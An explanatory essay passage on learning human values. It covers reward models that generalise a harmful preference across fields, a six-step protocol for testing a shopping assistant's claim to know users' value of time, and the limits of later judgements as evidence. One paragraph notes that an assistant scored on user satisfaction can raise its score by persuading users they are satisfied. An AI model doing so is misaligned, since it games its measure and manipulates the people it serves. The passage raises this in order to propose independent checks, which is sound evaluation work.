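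Reward models can extend a harmful preference beyond the field they were tuned on. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), tuning on just 1,000 pairs of medical answers produced a reward model that preferred the harmful answer in 99% of medical pairs and 86% of pairs from other fields. Tuning on financial answers raised those figures to 100% of financial pairs and 95% of pairs from other fields. A preference can therefore transfer to new fields without being one that people hold.

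How accurately a reward model predicts comparisons may be a poor guide to how useful it is. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports correlations of 0.03 to 0.37 between models' ranks on three tests and their ranks when developers used them to select answers or train a chatbot.

De Font-Reaulx argues that AI systems could generalise better if they learned why people value things. Suppose a vaccine lowers a woman's chance of flu from 10% to 4%, and avoiding flu is worth $500 to her. The vaccine is then worth 0.06 × $500 = $30 to her. A system that has learned that she wants to avoid flu can predict whether she would pay for a mask, which it couldn't do if it had learned only that she likes being vaccinated. He offers no experiment, but researchers could test the idea by withholding people's choices about masks from a system and having it forecast them from their choices about vaccines.

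### A protocol for testing a claim

Suppose a company says its shopping assistant has learned from each user's choices between fast and cheap delivery how much their time is worth to them, and can therefore book their flights. A fair test would have six steps.

1. **Commit to a model.** The company writes down a formula such as $V=-\text{price}-v\times\text{hours}$, where $v$ is the user's value for an hour, and sets $\beta$ at 0.05 per dollar. If a user's $v$ is $20, the formula gives −240 for a three-hour flight that costs $180 and −260 for a seven-hour flight that costs $120. The forecast is a 73% chance of the shorter flight.
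2. **Hide a choice domain.** The company may not use anyone's flight choices to build or tune the model.
3. **Name the rivals.** One is a coin toss. Another uses the same formula but gives every user the average value of time. If this rival does just as well, the assistant has learned about people in general but not about its users.
4. **Set a failure threshold.** The claim fails unless the assistant closes at least a quarter of the gap between the average-value rival and the ceiling, with a 95% interval for the improvement that excludes zero.
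5. **Lock everything.** Before the test starts, the company deposits its code, parameters and rules for excluding data with an outside group, which collects the flight choices.
6. **Score once and publish.** The outside group reports the registered score even if the claim fails.

Suppose the test gives these results, where lower log loss means a better forecast.

| Forecast | Choices predicted correctly | Average log loss |
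|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 0.69 |
| Average value of time for everyone | 67% | 0.61 |
| Each user's own value of time | 68% | 0.60 |
| Estimated ceiling | 76% | 0.50 |

Knowing each user's value of time closed only 0.01 of the 0.11 gap, or about 9%, so the claim about value of time has failed, even though the company could truthfully advertise that its assistant predicts 68% of flight choices. If the company suspects that employers paid for many of the flights, it would have good reason to run a new test on people who paid for their own.

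### When a correct forecast predicts a mistake

Suppose a later version of the assistant passes. It correctly predicts that a user will choose the cheap, seven-hour flight, and books it. But the choice turns out to be a mistake, because the user arrives exhausted and wishes they had paid the extra $60.

Researchers could keep people's later judgements, as well as their choices, out of a system's training data and test whether it predicts them. In an invented example, 80 out of 100 users take the cheap flight and 20 take the short one. A month later, 30 of the 80 wish they had taken the short flight, and two of the 20 wish they had taken the cheap one. A system that predicts the cheap flight for everyone is right about 80 choices but only 52 later judgements. A system that predicts the later judgements better may capture something about what users value that their choices don't show.

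People's later judgements of their choices can also be misleading. Someone who turns down insurance and then has a fire will regret it, even if the insurance was a bad deal. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking before people know the outcome. People may also defend a bad choice to avoid admitting a mistake. An assistant whose score depends on user satisfaction can raise that score by persuading users that they are satisfied. Someone other than the assistant should therefore ask the questions and check whether the assistant's messages changed the answers.

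People's views of their own choices are not stable either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that answers about values change with the order of the questions. They also describe a study in which people judged the Allais choices, heard an argument for one of the answers, and sometimes changed their minds. A researcher who uses later judgements has to decide whether to collect them before or after people hear such an argument. Later judgements are behaviour too, so many combinations of values and biases can explain them. Treating them as better evidence than the original choice is a normative assumption, though it may be reasonable.

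Some mistakes never lead to regret. De Font-Reaulx describes a smoker who values smoking only because he falsely believes that it hardly affects his health. He may endorse every cigarette for decades. Researchers could tell a randomly chosen half of a group of such smokers about the health risks and test whether an AI system had correctly forecast how many would want to stop. The experiment would show what people like him want once they know the risks, but not whether an assistant should buy him cigarettes today.
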